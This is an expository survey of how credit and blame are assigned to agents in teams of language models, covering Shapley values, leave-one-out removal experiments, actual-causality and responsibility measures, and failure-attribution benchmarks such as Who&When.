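*Shapley Q-value* (2019) was among the first papers to use the Shapley value to divide a shared reward among agents in training. It approximates the value because the exact calculation covers every coalition. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes two later methods. One, called SHAQ, came with a proof that the Shapley value exists in this setting. The other trained models of the game to estimate what each coalition would score, and used each agent's Shapley value as that agent's advantage, which COMA instead calculates from the agent's own alternative actions.

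These methods have to learn scores for many coalitions, which can make training unstable. *Shapley Machine* and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) try to avoid this by training the credits to satisfy the axioms directly, without calculating the formula. This may well be more stable, but the axioms determine the credits only for a given table of scores, so the method still has to learn what other teams would achieve.

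Some recent work on language models uses Shapley's name for a different calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents the Shapley formula, but it credits a worker agent with the reward for the full run minus the reward with that worker masked out, which is leave-one-out. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) correctly work through an example in which one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can collect 10. The pair gains 9, and each agent's Shapley value is 4.5. But for every coalition, their general formula uses the full team's reward minus the reward without the agent. Averaging identical numbers gives the same number, so the result is again leave-one-out. In their example, it would credit each agent with 9, or 18 in total.

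### Dividing a reward and judging an agent

People often defend the Shapley value as the fair measure of an agent because it is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. The strength of this argument depends on what the credits are for, since an axiom that suits payments may not suit a judgment of quality.

Efficiency is the clearest case, because payments must add up to the budget they come from, but quality scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If three agents can each do a job perfectly, all three should get full marks for quality. Efficiency instead makes them share the marks for one job, so the third identical agent lowers the credit of the other two.

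Additivity is useful for payments too, because agents receive the same amount whether the team pays them after each task or at the end of the month. As a measure of quality, though, the total doesn't show how reliable an agent is, which a buyer would want to know. An agent that adds 10 to the team's result on one task and subtracts 10 on the next has a total of 0, the same as an agent that never does anything.

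The null player axiom seems right for most payments, although someone might reasonably pay an agent to stand by in case of trouble. It can mislead badly about an agent's quality, because even an excellent translator is a null player on a team that has nothing to translate.

Symmetry is the easiest axiom to accept for both purposes, provided we remember how narrow the comparison is. The agent with the file and the agent with the key count as equals because they are interchangeable in this one table, even though one of them might be able to do many other jobs.

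So the argument works fairly well for dividing a reward among agents that have already worked together, if everyone accepts the scores and the equal weighting of joining orders. Even then, the result may not keep everyone on the team. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) assumes a convex game, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In such games, no group of agents could get more by leaving than its members' Shapley values give them. The bug hunt isn't convex, and A gets 6 although it could find 8 bugs alone. If each agent could sell its own bugs separately, no division of the 10 would keep both A and B, since A would need at least 8 to stay and B at least 5. This would matter to companies that pool their agents, though it hardly matters when one owner runs all the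 programs.

The argument is much weaker for judging an agent's quality. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an evaluation of a player's prospects in a game, and those prospects depend on who else is playing. The value can still rank agents sensibly within one team, because an agent that adds at least as much as another to every coalition containing neither never ranks lower.

Serrano's example of two parliaments shows how much the Shapley value of a party with one seat can depend on how the other seats are divided. Each parliament has 100 seats, and a law needs 51 votes to pass. In the first, two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each. Every one-seat party has a Shapley value of 0.1, because the large parties compete for its vote. In the second, two parties have 46 seats each, one has five, and three have one each. The one-seat parties have a value of zero,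 because either large party can win with the five-seat party alone and never needs them.

The same thing can happen to an agent that moves to a new team. C's credit of 0.5 averages what it adds alone (1), to B (1), to A (0) and to the two together (0). An operator who always runs all three agents doesn't need most of these numbers. Hellman and Peretz make a similar point about people, arguing that an average over every possible coalition is implausible when some coalitions would never form. A buyer who wants to pair C with a new agent, D, has a different problem, because none of the eight scores is for a team that includes D. C might help D find ten more bugs or keep it from finding any, and either result would be consistent with a Shapley value of 0.5 in the old team.

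## What removal and Shapley methods find in teams of language models

The bug-hunting example used eight exact scores, but for a real team of language models, each score is an estimate from expensive runs. Lu and colleagues tested leave-one-out and the Shapley value under these conditions, mainly with teams whose agents all used GPT-5.4.

The teams worked on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting Minecraft items), WorkBench (office tasks with calendars, emails and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

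Each team also had four possible layouts. In the independent layout, every worker attempts the whole task alone, and the majority answer becomes the team's answer. In the decentralized layout, the workers exchange findings after each round. In the centralized layout, an orchestrator gives each worker part of the task and writes the final answer, and the workers can't contact one another. The hybrid layout also has an orchestrator but lets the workers share their findings.

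Lu and colleagues scored an agent by removing it, asking a judge model to imagine that it was absent, replacing its model with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, or rewriting its prompt to improve it. The score is the resulting change in the team's success rate, so its sign is the reverse of the one used in the previous sections. An agent with a leave-one-out credit of +0.2 there would score −0.2 for removal here, and a positive removal score means that the team did better without the agent.

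Removing an agent usually did harm. Of the 80 Shapley values for removal, 73 were negative, and none of the seven positive ones exceeded 0.017. Replacing an agent's model had a smaller median effect, 0.012 compared with 0.026 for removal, and 46% of the replacements helped. Rewriting the prompt helped in 61% of cases.

Which agent had the largest effect also depended on the intervention. In the two LiveCodeBench layouts without an orchestrator, the agent that writes the code had Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64 for removal, by far the largest in magnitude among the workers. Improving that agent's prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03, so a team can depend heavily on an agent that has little room to improve.

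### Is the Shapley value worth the extra runs?

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked the agents similarly but not identically. Their rank correlation, averaged over benchmarks and layouts, was 0.82 for removal and about 0.65 for model replacement, with the other two interventions in between.

Agreement was much worse for removal on WorkBench, at 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralized one, although it reached 0.90 in the centralized one. Two of the five WorkBench workers have the same role, handling customer records and email. When no orchestrator divides the work between them, either can cover for the other, so leave-one-out gives neither much credit. Jiang and colleagues consider this failure so predictable that they kept teams with duplicate roles out of their main experiment.

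Duplication may not be the only cause. When Lu and colleagues repeated the WorkBench test with a different model, the correlations in these two layouts were again low, at 0.36 and 0.10. They point out that the team's score had stopped rising before all the workers had joined. The differences between workers were therefore small, and luck could easily change their order.

Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than the Shapley value. For a team of six, leave-one-out needs seven evaluations and the Shapley value needs 63. Despite this ninefold difference, leave-one-out used only 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer tokens for removal, because it always runs a full or nearly full team, while many coalitions in the Shapley calculation are small and use fewer tokens. On PlanCraft, removal cost $213 with leave-one-out and $705 with the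 Shapley value. The largest token savings came from model replacement, which keeps every role filled in every run.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the extra accuracy is useful by using the rankings to decide which agents to intervene on. They applied an intervention to the top-ranked agent, then to the top two, and so on through the whole team, and averaged the success rates across these steps. The result was typically 0.38, and it was only 0.004 lower on average with leave-one-out rankings than with Shapley rankings. The largest gap in any setting was 0.040. The choice of intervention and layout made much more difference, moving the same average between 0.26 and 0.49 within a single benchmark.

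This is good evidence that leave-one-out is enough for choosing which agent to change first in teams of this size. But it somewhat understates how much a bad ranking hurts results, because every ranking starts with the same unchanged team and ends with the same fully changed one.

Removing the top-ranked agent improved or preserved success in 12 of 16 settings and cut token use by up to 33%. The largest gain in success was 8 percentage points, on decentralized WorkBench. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the benefit unless it is remeasured on new tasks.

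### Why the orchestrator looks so important

In every centralized and hybrid team, the orchestrator had the most negative removal score, between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing the orchestrator's model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03.

The orchestrator has no tools for doing the task itself. The workers depend on it for their assignments, and it decides when to stop and writes the final answer. Removing it takes away all of these functions at once, but how well a model performed them apparently mattered little here.

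In an earlier version of the experiments, the WorkBench agents used Claude 3.5 Haiku. The centralized team succeeded on 39% of the tasks and the hybrid team on 36%. Removing the orchestrator lowered both rates to about zero. Removing an agent can't lower a team's score by more than the whole score, so an orchestrator in this position gets the top rank whether it plans well or badly.

In the same centralized team, removing the worker that handled calendars raised success from 39% to 55%, or eight more tasks out of 50. The gain suggests that the worker was getting in the way, perhaps by acting on other workers' tasks or by giving the orchestrator more to coordinate. Lu and colleagues take such gains as a sign of redundant agents, but removing an agent that was only redundant would leave the score unchanged.

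Replacement scores also varied with the substitute. Lu and colleagues tested five substitutes on PlanCraft, in teams that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Success stayed near its original level when Llama-3.1-8B replaced three agents, but fell by 5 or 6 points with each of the three Qwen3 models, which were all at least as large. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

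### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Rerunning a team is expensive, so several researchers have looked for a substitute. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (2023) had agents rate one another and calculated an importance score from the ratings. It found the score promising in a small comparison with Shapley values, covering three teams of three agents.

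*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) approximates the effect of removing one agent from a debate. In these debates, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A true leave-one-out test repeats the entire debate without one agent. The paper's method instead adds a single round at the end, telling the remaining agents to ignore that agent's responses and answer again. The number of tokens used to test one agent then grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas the number used by a new debate grows with the square of the number of agents and also with the number of rounds.

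The tests covered nine combinations of team size and task, with teams of three to five agents working on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short biographies. For a strong agent, imagined removal, in which the other agents ignored it, moved the team's accuracy in the same direction as real removal in six of the nine. For a weak agent, it did so in eight. The sizes of the changes matched less well. Removing a strong agent lowered a three-agent team's score on the biographies from 59.5 to 46.8, while ignoring it lowered the score only to 55.9. On the mathematics problems, real removal lowered a three-agent team's score by 0.4 points and imagined removal raised it by 5. Many of these differences are no larger than the reported margins of error, so the method may identify a very good or very bad debater but can't reliably measure its contribution.

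Lu and colleagues used a separate judge that reads the task and the full transcript, with labels marking the agents to ignore, and predicts whether the task would still succeed without them. On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions differed from the result of the real run in 30% to 52% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The judges were better at ranking coalitions than at predicting their scores. In the earlier experiments, one judge's ranking of the coalitions in centralized PlanCraft teams correlated at 0.86 with the real ranking, but its predicted success rates were less accurate than simply assigning every coalition the average rate. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the transcripts are longer and contain more reasoning, even the rank correlations were mostly close to zero.

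A likely reason is that the agents wrote the transcript while the missing agent was still on the team. If a scout reports that the left door is open and the runner repeats this, deleting the scout's messages leaves the fact in the runner's. The judge also has to guess what the runner would have done without the scout's message. The leftover information tends to make the team look too strong without the agent, and the judges did err in this direction. For GPT-5.4 teams, they predicted higher average success as agents were removed than was measured in 14 of 16 settings, by 0.11 on average.

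Leave-one-out on PlanCraft still cost much less with a judge (about $3) than with real removals ($213). An engineer could reasonably use a judge to choose which agents to test first, but shouldn't drop an agent because of the judge's answer.

### Coalitions that a workflow cannot run

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiveMind*, instead used the team's structure to reduce the computation needed. Their stock-trading team has seven agents in three layers. Three analysts study the news, share prices and company accounts. Three outlook agents read the analysts' reports and make a bullish, a bearish and a neutral case. A trader then reads these cases and decides what to do.

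DAG-Shapley is a method for workflows in which information never flows in a circle, a structure called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A coalition can run only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst, and a chain of agents connecting the two, which in this team requires an outlook agent. There are seven ways to choose at least one of the three analysts and seven ways to choose at least one of the three outlook agents, so only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 coalitions can run. The method gives the others a score of zero without running them.

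The method also reuses agents' outputs across coalitions. The three analysts each write their report once, which takes 3 model calls in total. Each outlook agent needs one call for each of the seven possible sets of reports, 21 in total, and the trader needs one for each of the 49 coalitions. That makes 73 calls, compared with 448 if every agent ran again in every coalition. Reuse is valid only if an agent gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so Xia and colleagues turned off the models' random sampling.

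They report that the credits were identical to ordinary Shapley values in every case they tested. This confirms the shortcut but doesn't justify scoring the missing coalitions as zero, a choice that strongly affects the trader's credit. Suppose every coalition that can run scores exactly 1, regardless of which analysts and outlook agents take part. The trader's Shapley value is then 9/14, or about 0.64, and each of the other six agents gets about 0.06. The trader gets more than ten times as much credit as any other agent because only the trader can place an order.

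HiveMind uses these credits to choose which agent's prompt to rewrite. Every five trading days, it finds the agent with the lowest Shapley value and, if that value is below a threshold, adds lessons from the agent's recent successes and failures to its prompt. The team score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by how much the returns fluctuate, which is negative when the team does worse than the risk-free rate. If every coalition that can run scored −1, the trader would get −0.64, the lowest value on the team, and its prompt would be the candidate for rewriting. The team's structure therefore tends to make a rewrite of the trader's prompt less likely in good weeks and more likely in bad ones, regardless of the quality of its decisions.

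The rewriting seemed to help. Xia and colleagues tested four technology stocks in two three-month periods, and returns were higher than with fixed prompts in all eight comparisons. In the rising market, the return was 13.7% instead of 4.4% for Meta's shares, and 27.6% instead of 27.1% for Apple's. But they didn't compare their method with rewriting the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the results don't show that the Shapley value picked the right agent.

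Lu and colleagues ranked agents by how much the team gained from giving each one a better prompt, and compared this ranking with HiveMind's, which uses removal-based Shapley values. Over the first three agents, their ranking led to success rates 2 to 6 points higher on every benchmark. On WorkBench, improving the top-ranked agent's prompt gained 11 points with their ranking and 4 with HiveMind's. This makes sense because someone rewriting prompts wants to know how much an agent can improve, while removal measures how much the team needs it.

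### A Product Manager with a veto

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that imitates a software company. A Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An Architect designs the program from that document, a Project Manager divides the design into tasks, an Engineer writes the code, and a QA Engineer tests it.

*Agent That Matters* applied removal and Shapley methods to this team on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It found that the Product Manager was a dominant "veto player", which in game theory is a player without whom no coalition can succeed. The QA Engineer's contribution was negligible or negative. Leave-one-out was again a reliable stand-in for the Shapley value. Imagined removal was not a faithful substitute for real removal, and it increased token use.

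The veto is largely what one would expect from how the team is connected. Hong and colleagues state that an agent acts only after it has received everything it depends on, and the Architect depends on the requirements document. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) adds that each role works from the previous role's output, not from the shared task environment. If the Product Manager is removed, the Architect may have nothing to start from. A short script that copied the user's request into the document might restore much of the score, particularly when the request is for a single Python function.

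Lu and colleagues also tested MetaGPT on MBPP, but they replaced agents' models, swapping GPT-4o-mini for Qwen3 Coder 30B. Replacing the Product Manager's model raised the share of problems solved by 22 percentage points, while replacing the Architect's lowered it by 16. Replacing the models of the Product Manager, the Project Manager and the Engineer together raised the share from 62% to 79%. The 22-point gain from the Product Manager's model alone would have brought it to about 84%, so the benefits of several replacements don't simply add up.

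The Product Manager therefore appeared indispensable in one study and the best candidate for replacement in the other. These findings are compatible because the team needs a requirements document but GPT-4o-mini wasn't a good choice for writing it.

The QA Engineer's low score may also have little to do with the quality of its tests, because the Engineer had already done much of the testing. In MetaGPT, the Engineer can run its own code and fix errors, with up to three retries. Hong and colleagues found that this feature raised the success rate on MBPP by 5.4 points, so testing was valuable. A second tester might find much more on a large program with many interacting parts.

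### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

The ranking of agents can change with the measure, even when the agents and the substitute stay the same. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which a primary care doctor assigns each case to specialists. A lead physician summarizes their discussion, one reviewer extracts their reasoning for later use, and another checks the final advice for safety and ethics. The researchers replaced the models in individual roles and measured the effect on MedQA, a test of diagnosis and medical knowledge, and on MedEthicsQA, a test of medical ethics.

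The two rankings were nearly opposite. Keeping the specialists on their original model, GPT-5-mini, raised accuracy on MedQA by 1.6 points but lowered the ethics score by 6. Keeping the safety reviewer on GPT-5-mini barely changed MedQA accuracy and raised the ethics score by 8.

The ethics result is the stronger of the two. The MedQA test had only 100 questions, so 1.6 points is fewer than two questions, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking carried little information on that benchmark. A ranking that is mostly noise can look like the reverse of another by chance. The audit shows that some roles affect the ethics score without visibly affecting accuracy, so an accuracy-based credit score is a poor guide to the team's ethical behavior.

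When the ethics ranking was used to choose agents, replacing their models also worked better than removing them. Replacing the models of the specialists, the primary care doctor and the reasoning reviewer raised the ethics score from 73.3% to 76.5%, while accuracy on MedQA fell from 93.3% to 91.7%. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score to 69.9%. Replacing only the lowest-ranked agent's model gave the best ethics score, 78.9%.

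### The model, the role or the wiring

In the main experiments of Lu and colleagues, every agent on a team used the same model, so a better model can't explain why one worker got far more credit than another. The difference must have come from the workers' roles, their tools, their positions in the workflow, how well the model suited each role, or luck.

A worker's tools can greatly affect its credit. In PlanCraft, the Crafter and the Validator received the most credit, and both can search for recipes, move items and use the furnace, while the Recipe Scout can only search. Giving the Scout the Crafter's tools would probably raise its credit, even with the same model.

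Model replacement comes closer to measuring the model. *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a Shapley calculation on this idea. The workflow has four components, including planning and reflection, and the players are upgrades to the components' models rather than the components themselves. The four possible upgrades give 16 combinations, all of which can run. The credit belongs to the upgrade, and part of it may still come from how well the upgrades work together.

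Even this doesn't give a model a single score, because a model can be good in one role and poor in another. *CAM* (2026), a study of code-writing teams, found that assigning different models to roles according to their relative strengths improved the success rate by up to 7.2%. In MetaGPT, switching from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3 Coder helped in the Product Manager's role but hurt in the Architect's.

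An engineer can investigate why an agent scores highly by changing one thing at a time. Replacing the agent's model shows how much the score depends on the model, and exchanging tools with another agent does the same for the tools. To test the agent's connections to the rest of the team, the engineer can replace the agent with a script that only passes messages along. If the team does as well with the script, it needed the connections but not the agent's judgment.

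## Blaming one agent for one failure

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value usually describe what an agent adds on average. After a serious failure, people want to know which agent caused it, and that could be an agent that helps in most runs.

Under the traditional test, an agent caused a failure if the failure would not have happened "but for" the agent's action. For example, if a research agent copies a wrong figure into a report that would otherwise have been correct, the agent caused the failure.

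The test breaks down when two agents each make an error that alone would ruin the result. Suppose one agent gets a company's revenue wrong, another gets its debt wrong, and the client rejects any report with a wrong figure. Correcting either figure alone wouldn't have saved the report, so according to the test neither agent caused the rejection.

The test also fails when one error takes effect before another that would have caused the same harm. Suppose cleanup agent A deletes a customer's file at noon, and agent B runs at one o'clock with the same faulty instruction. Under the test, A is not to blame, even though it deleted the file, because B would have deleted it anyway. B is not to blame either, because the file was already gone.

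### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles both cases. As Chockler and Halpern summarize it in *Responsibility and Blame*, an action can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some other circumstances. The definition also limits which circumstances count.

The analysis starts with a causal model, which is a list of variables (such as whether A ran and whether A deleted the file) and a rule for how each depends on the others. A's run is a cause of the loss if it passes these steps:

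1. A did run, and the file was lost.
2. We separate the variables on the path from A's run to the loss from all the others. We may give the others values they didn't really have, such as B not running.
3. In this altered situation, the file survives if A doesn't run.
4. The file is still lost if A does run, even if we reset any of the variables on the path to their real values.

A final condition excludes irrelevant additions, such as "A ran and the office lights were on".

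A passes if we suppose B didn't run. To test B, we suppose A didn't run, and the file's survival then depends on B. But the path from B's run to the loss includes the variable "B deletes the file", which was actually false because there was no file left to delete. If we reset it to false, the file survives even though B runs, so B fails the fourth step. Chockler and Halpern apply the same reasoning to two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where only the child whose rock arrives first is a cause of its breaking.

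The wrong debt figure and the wrong revenue figure in the report are both causes of the result. If either had been right, the result would have depended on the other.

These verdicts depend on the model. If it includes only whether each cleanup agent ran and whether the file was lost, A and B look identical and both count as causes. For AI teams, a log without the order of events may therefore be useless for assigning blame. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better.

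### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility. An agent's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent, or 0 if the agent isn't a cause.

Suppose 11 agents vote on an answer and the wrong one wins 11–0. Five agents would have to switch sides to make the vote 6–5, and then any one of the remaining six could change the result alone. So k is 5, and each agent has responsibility 1/6. If the wrong answer wins 6–5, any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 for them and each has responsibility 1. The five who voted for the right answer have responsibility 0.

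Responsibility measures how close an agent came to deciding this particular outcome, so it would be a poor way to divide a bill for damages. The voters' responsibilities aren't shares of a total, since they sum to about 1.8 in the first vote and 6 in the second. By contrast, the Shapley value of a majority vote among 11 equal voters is 1/11 each, however they voted.

Each of the two wrong figures gets 1/2, and so does agent A's deletion of the file. A is the only cause of the loss but only half responsible for it, because the formula also reflects whether something else would have produced the same outcome.

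Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Neither measure is a moral verdict, because both ignore intentions.

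### When agents react to one another

When responsibility is measured by counting changes, an agent can also lower its responsibility by making more mistakes. If an agent makes two errors and each is enough to ruin the result, each error has responsibility 1/2, whereas a single error would have responsibility 1. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes measures that prevent this.

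They also discuss a problem that arises when agents act in turn. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin, who would add poison only after seeing the antidote, sees it and poisons the coffee, and the victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote seems to have caused the survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. Their own definition therefore takes into account what information each agent based its decision on.

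They tested the definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In a version with 12 moves, correcting for such problems changed the players' responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The problem should be common in teams of language models, where most messages are replies. Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find them.

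Sometimes an action matters only because of how a partner responds. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it and the patient dies. If the AI had suggested E, the clinician would have rejected it and chosen a third treatment that would have saved the patient. The AI's choice of C then counts as a cause of death under the but-for test, even though E might have been no better a treatment.

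Their method uses three versions of events to isolate the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. In the first, the AI suggests E, and we note what the clinician does. In the second, everything happens as it really did. The third keeps the AI's real suggestion of C but has the clinician act as if the AI had suggested E. Here the patient survives in the third version, so the whole effect of changing the suggestion passes through the clinician.

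In simulations, much of an action's effect often came through other agents. But a record of what happened generally isn't enough to determine these effects, so the method needs an extra assumption about how chance enters the process.

### Naming the agent from a log

Engineers usually have a log of what a team of language models did, but rarely a causal model of the team. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. It has 184 logs from 127 systems. Most of the logs come from teams that an algorithm assembled for a particular question, and the rest come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator, a web surfer and other specialists.

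In each log, three experts labeled the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

This is a but-for test with the unusual assumption that the agents do everything correctly after the corrected step. In the example with two wrong figures, whichever agent erred first gets the blame, because the definition also corrects the later error. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead let the run continue as it naturally would from the corrected step. The other wrong figure would then still ruin the report, so neither error would be decisive.

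Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. Giving the model the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Showing it one step at a time was best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Results have improved a lot since then. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two parts of the benchmark.

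| | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step | Algorithm-built teams: agent | Algorithm-built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods, without the correct answer | 53 | 9 | 51 | 17 |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 74 | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | 82 | 36 | 67 | 51 |

Liao and colleagues trace the wrong answer back through the messages that contributed to it, marking where an error entered and where other agents passed it on. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. As with the judges that predicted the effect of removing an agent, nobody reruns the team to test this judgment.

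Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models. Opus 5 did about as well this way as GPT-4o did with the more elaborate method, so better models alone may account for much of the progress. However, judging from the percentages, the study apparently used only 28 logs from the hand-built team, so each log accounts for about 3.6 percentage points.

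*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the responsible agent with 72.3% accuracy and the responsible step with 52.7% across both parts of the benchmark, among the best results of 2026. The method also tracks which steps used which information. In one log, the web surfer retrieved a correct table of films, but another agent overlooked the film in tenth place, so the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly attributed the error to the agent that misread the table.

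Some of the low step scores may come from models miscounting the steps. When Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 a whole log at once, it named the exact step 17.9% of the time but came within one step 46.7% of the time. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built team from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and including the experts' guidelines in the prompt.

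### Uncertain labels and planted errors

The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the logs and found the labels uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the labeled step 7% of the time on those 14 logs and 53% of the time on the other 15.

In nine of the uncertain cases, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, two agents had both made mistakes. For example, an orchestrator told the web surfer to click on a button that didn't exist, and the web surfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a method should give a set of plausible explanations for such failures instead of a single culprit. That seems right to me for these cases, because a single label hides disagreement about what the agents should have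 done.

Planting the errors avoids much of this uncertainty. According to *ReCast* (2026), the larger benchmark Who&When Pro is built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. Deng and colleagues correctly identified the step with the error in 80.3% of 300 such text logs. But because each run would have succeeded without the inserted error, the benchmark largely leaves out the hard case in which two agents independently make errors that would each cause the run to fail.

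Planted errors can also leave clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems, even though it was given the reasoning at each step separately and couldn't compare it with the rest of the run. In one system, the log contained no reasoning after the planted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. The clues are therefore a strong reason to distrust models trained on these logs, but a weaker reason to dismiss the results of Deng and colleagues, who didn't train their models on the labels.

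### Changing the run and trying again

A diagnosis from a log is a guess about what would have happened without the suspected error, and a rerun can test it. DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, splits a failed run into its separate attempts and proposes an error in each. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, restores the team to its state just before that point, and runs it from there three times.

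DoVer counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edited instruction but make little or no progress. Many results are inconclusive, often because the agents don't follow the edited instruction.

The edits succeeded in 17.6% of trials on the Who&When questions, 27.5% on an easier set and 49% on school mathematics problems. On the Who&When questions, about 16% of the diagnoses were validated and 18% refuted, which left over 60% unresolved. In several unresolved cases, the web surfer couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After Ma and colleagues fixed these problems, DoVer solved three more cases. Searching the logs for a bad decision would not have revealed the cause of these failures, because the agent lacked a tool.

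A successful rerun is better evidence than a plausible reading of the log, but it shows only that an edit can repair the run. The edited agent may not have been at fault. For example, a very detailed instruction might help a web surfer complete a task it should have managed with the original instruction. Several different edits may also each repair the same run. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, a fair test should compare the edited reruns with the same number of unedited ones.

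### Tracing what supported the answer

Jiang and colleagues' method, which they call semantic cooperative games, also avoids reruns. For each part of the final answer that earns marks, it finds the smallest sets of agents whose statements were enough to support that part, and divides the marks using the Shapley value.

In their example, agent B supplies the key evidence and agent E writes the answer from it. Agent C rewrites B's evidence, while A and D add background and a summary that the answer doesn't need. B and E can produce the answer without C, so each gets half the credit and the other three get none.

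Jiang and colleagues compared the method with Shapley values computed from reruns on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked independently. The method's rank correlation with those values was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out, and it needed 85.7% fewer model calls than the full set of reruns. These results are encouraging, but independent agents are the easiest case, since removing one doesn't change what the others write.

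They also corrupted agents' outputs in four more complex workflows. The agents with the most credit usually did the most damage when they failed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for medium and strong corruption. The exceptions were agents that contributed little content but controlled enough of the workflow to make it fail. Such an agent may deserve most of the blame for a failure even if it would deserve almost no credit for a success.

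A checker that reads a faulty draft and lets it through without comment is particularly hard to assess this way, because it adds no statement for the method to trace.

### An error that a partner should have caught

Suppose a writer puts a wrong figure in a report and a checker approves it. The report would have been fine if either the writer had got the figure right or the checker had caught the mistake. Both therefore pass the but-for test and have responsibility 1.

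Methods that read logs need a rule for such cases. Who&When gives priority to the earliest error, so it blames the writer. Liao and colleagues usually treat a later agent as passing the error on, unless it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision about how the run proceeds. Approving a report might well count as such a decision. *VerifyMAS* (2026) can blame several agents, but it doesn't blame an agent for following a faulty agent's instructions unless its own actions also contributed to the failure.

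The checker's blame should depend on its job and on what it could see. If it had the original source and instructions to compare the figures, it should have known about the error, and its blame is close to 1. If it saw only the finished report, and one in ten such reports contains an error it can't detect, its blame for approving the report is about 0.1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. An agent that notices an error and tries but fails to repair it is a separate case. Yang and colleagues object to marking every step after the first error as wrong, because this penalizes attempts at repair.

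The agent to blame for a failure may not be the best one for an engineer to fix. Suppose the writer makes an error in 100 of 1,000 reports and the checker catches 80 of them, so 20 reports fail. Under the earliest-error rule, the writer is blamed for all 20 failures. But halving the number of errors the checker misses would prevent 10 failures, the same number as halving the writer's errors, and it might be much easier.

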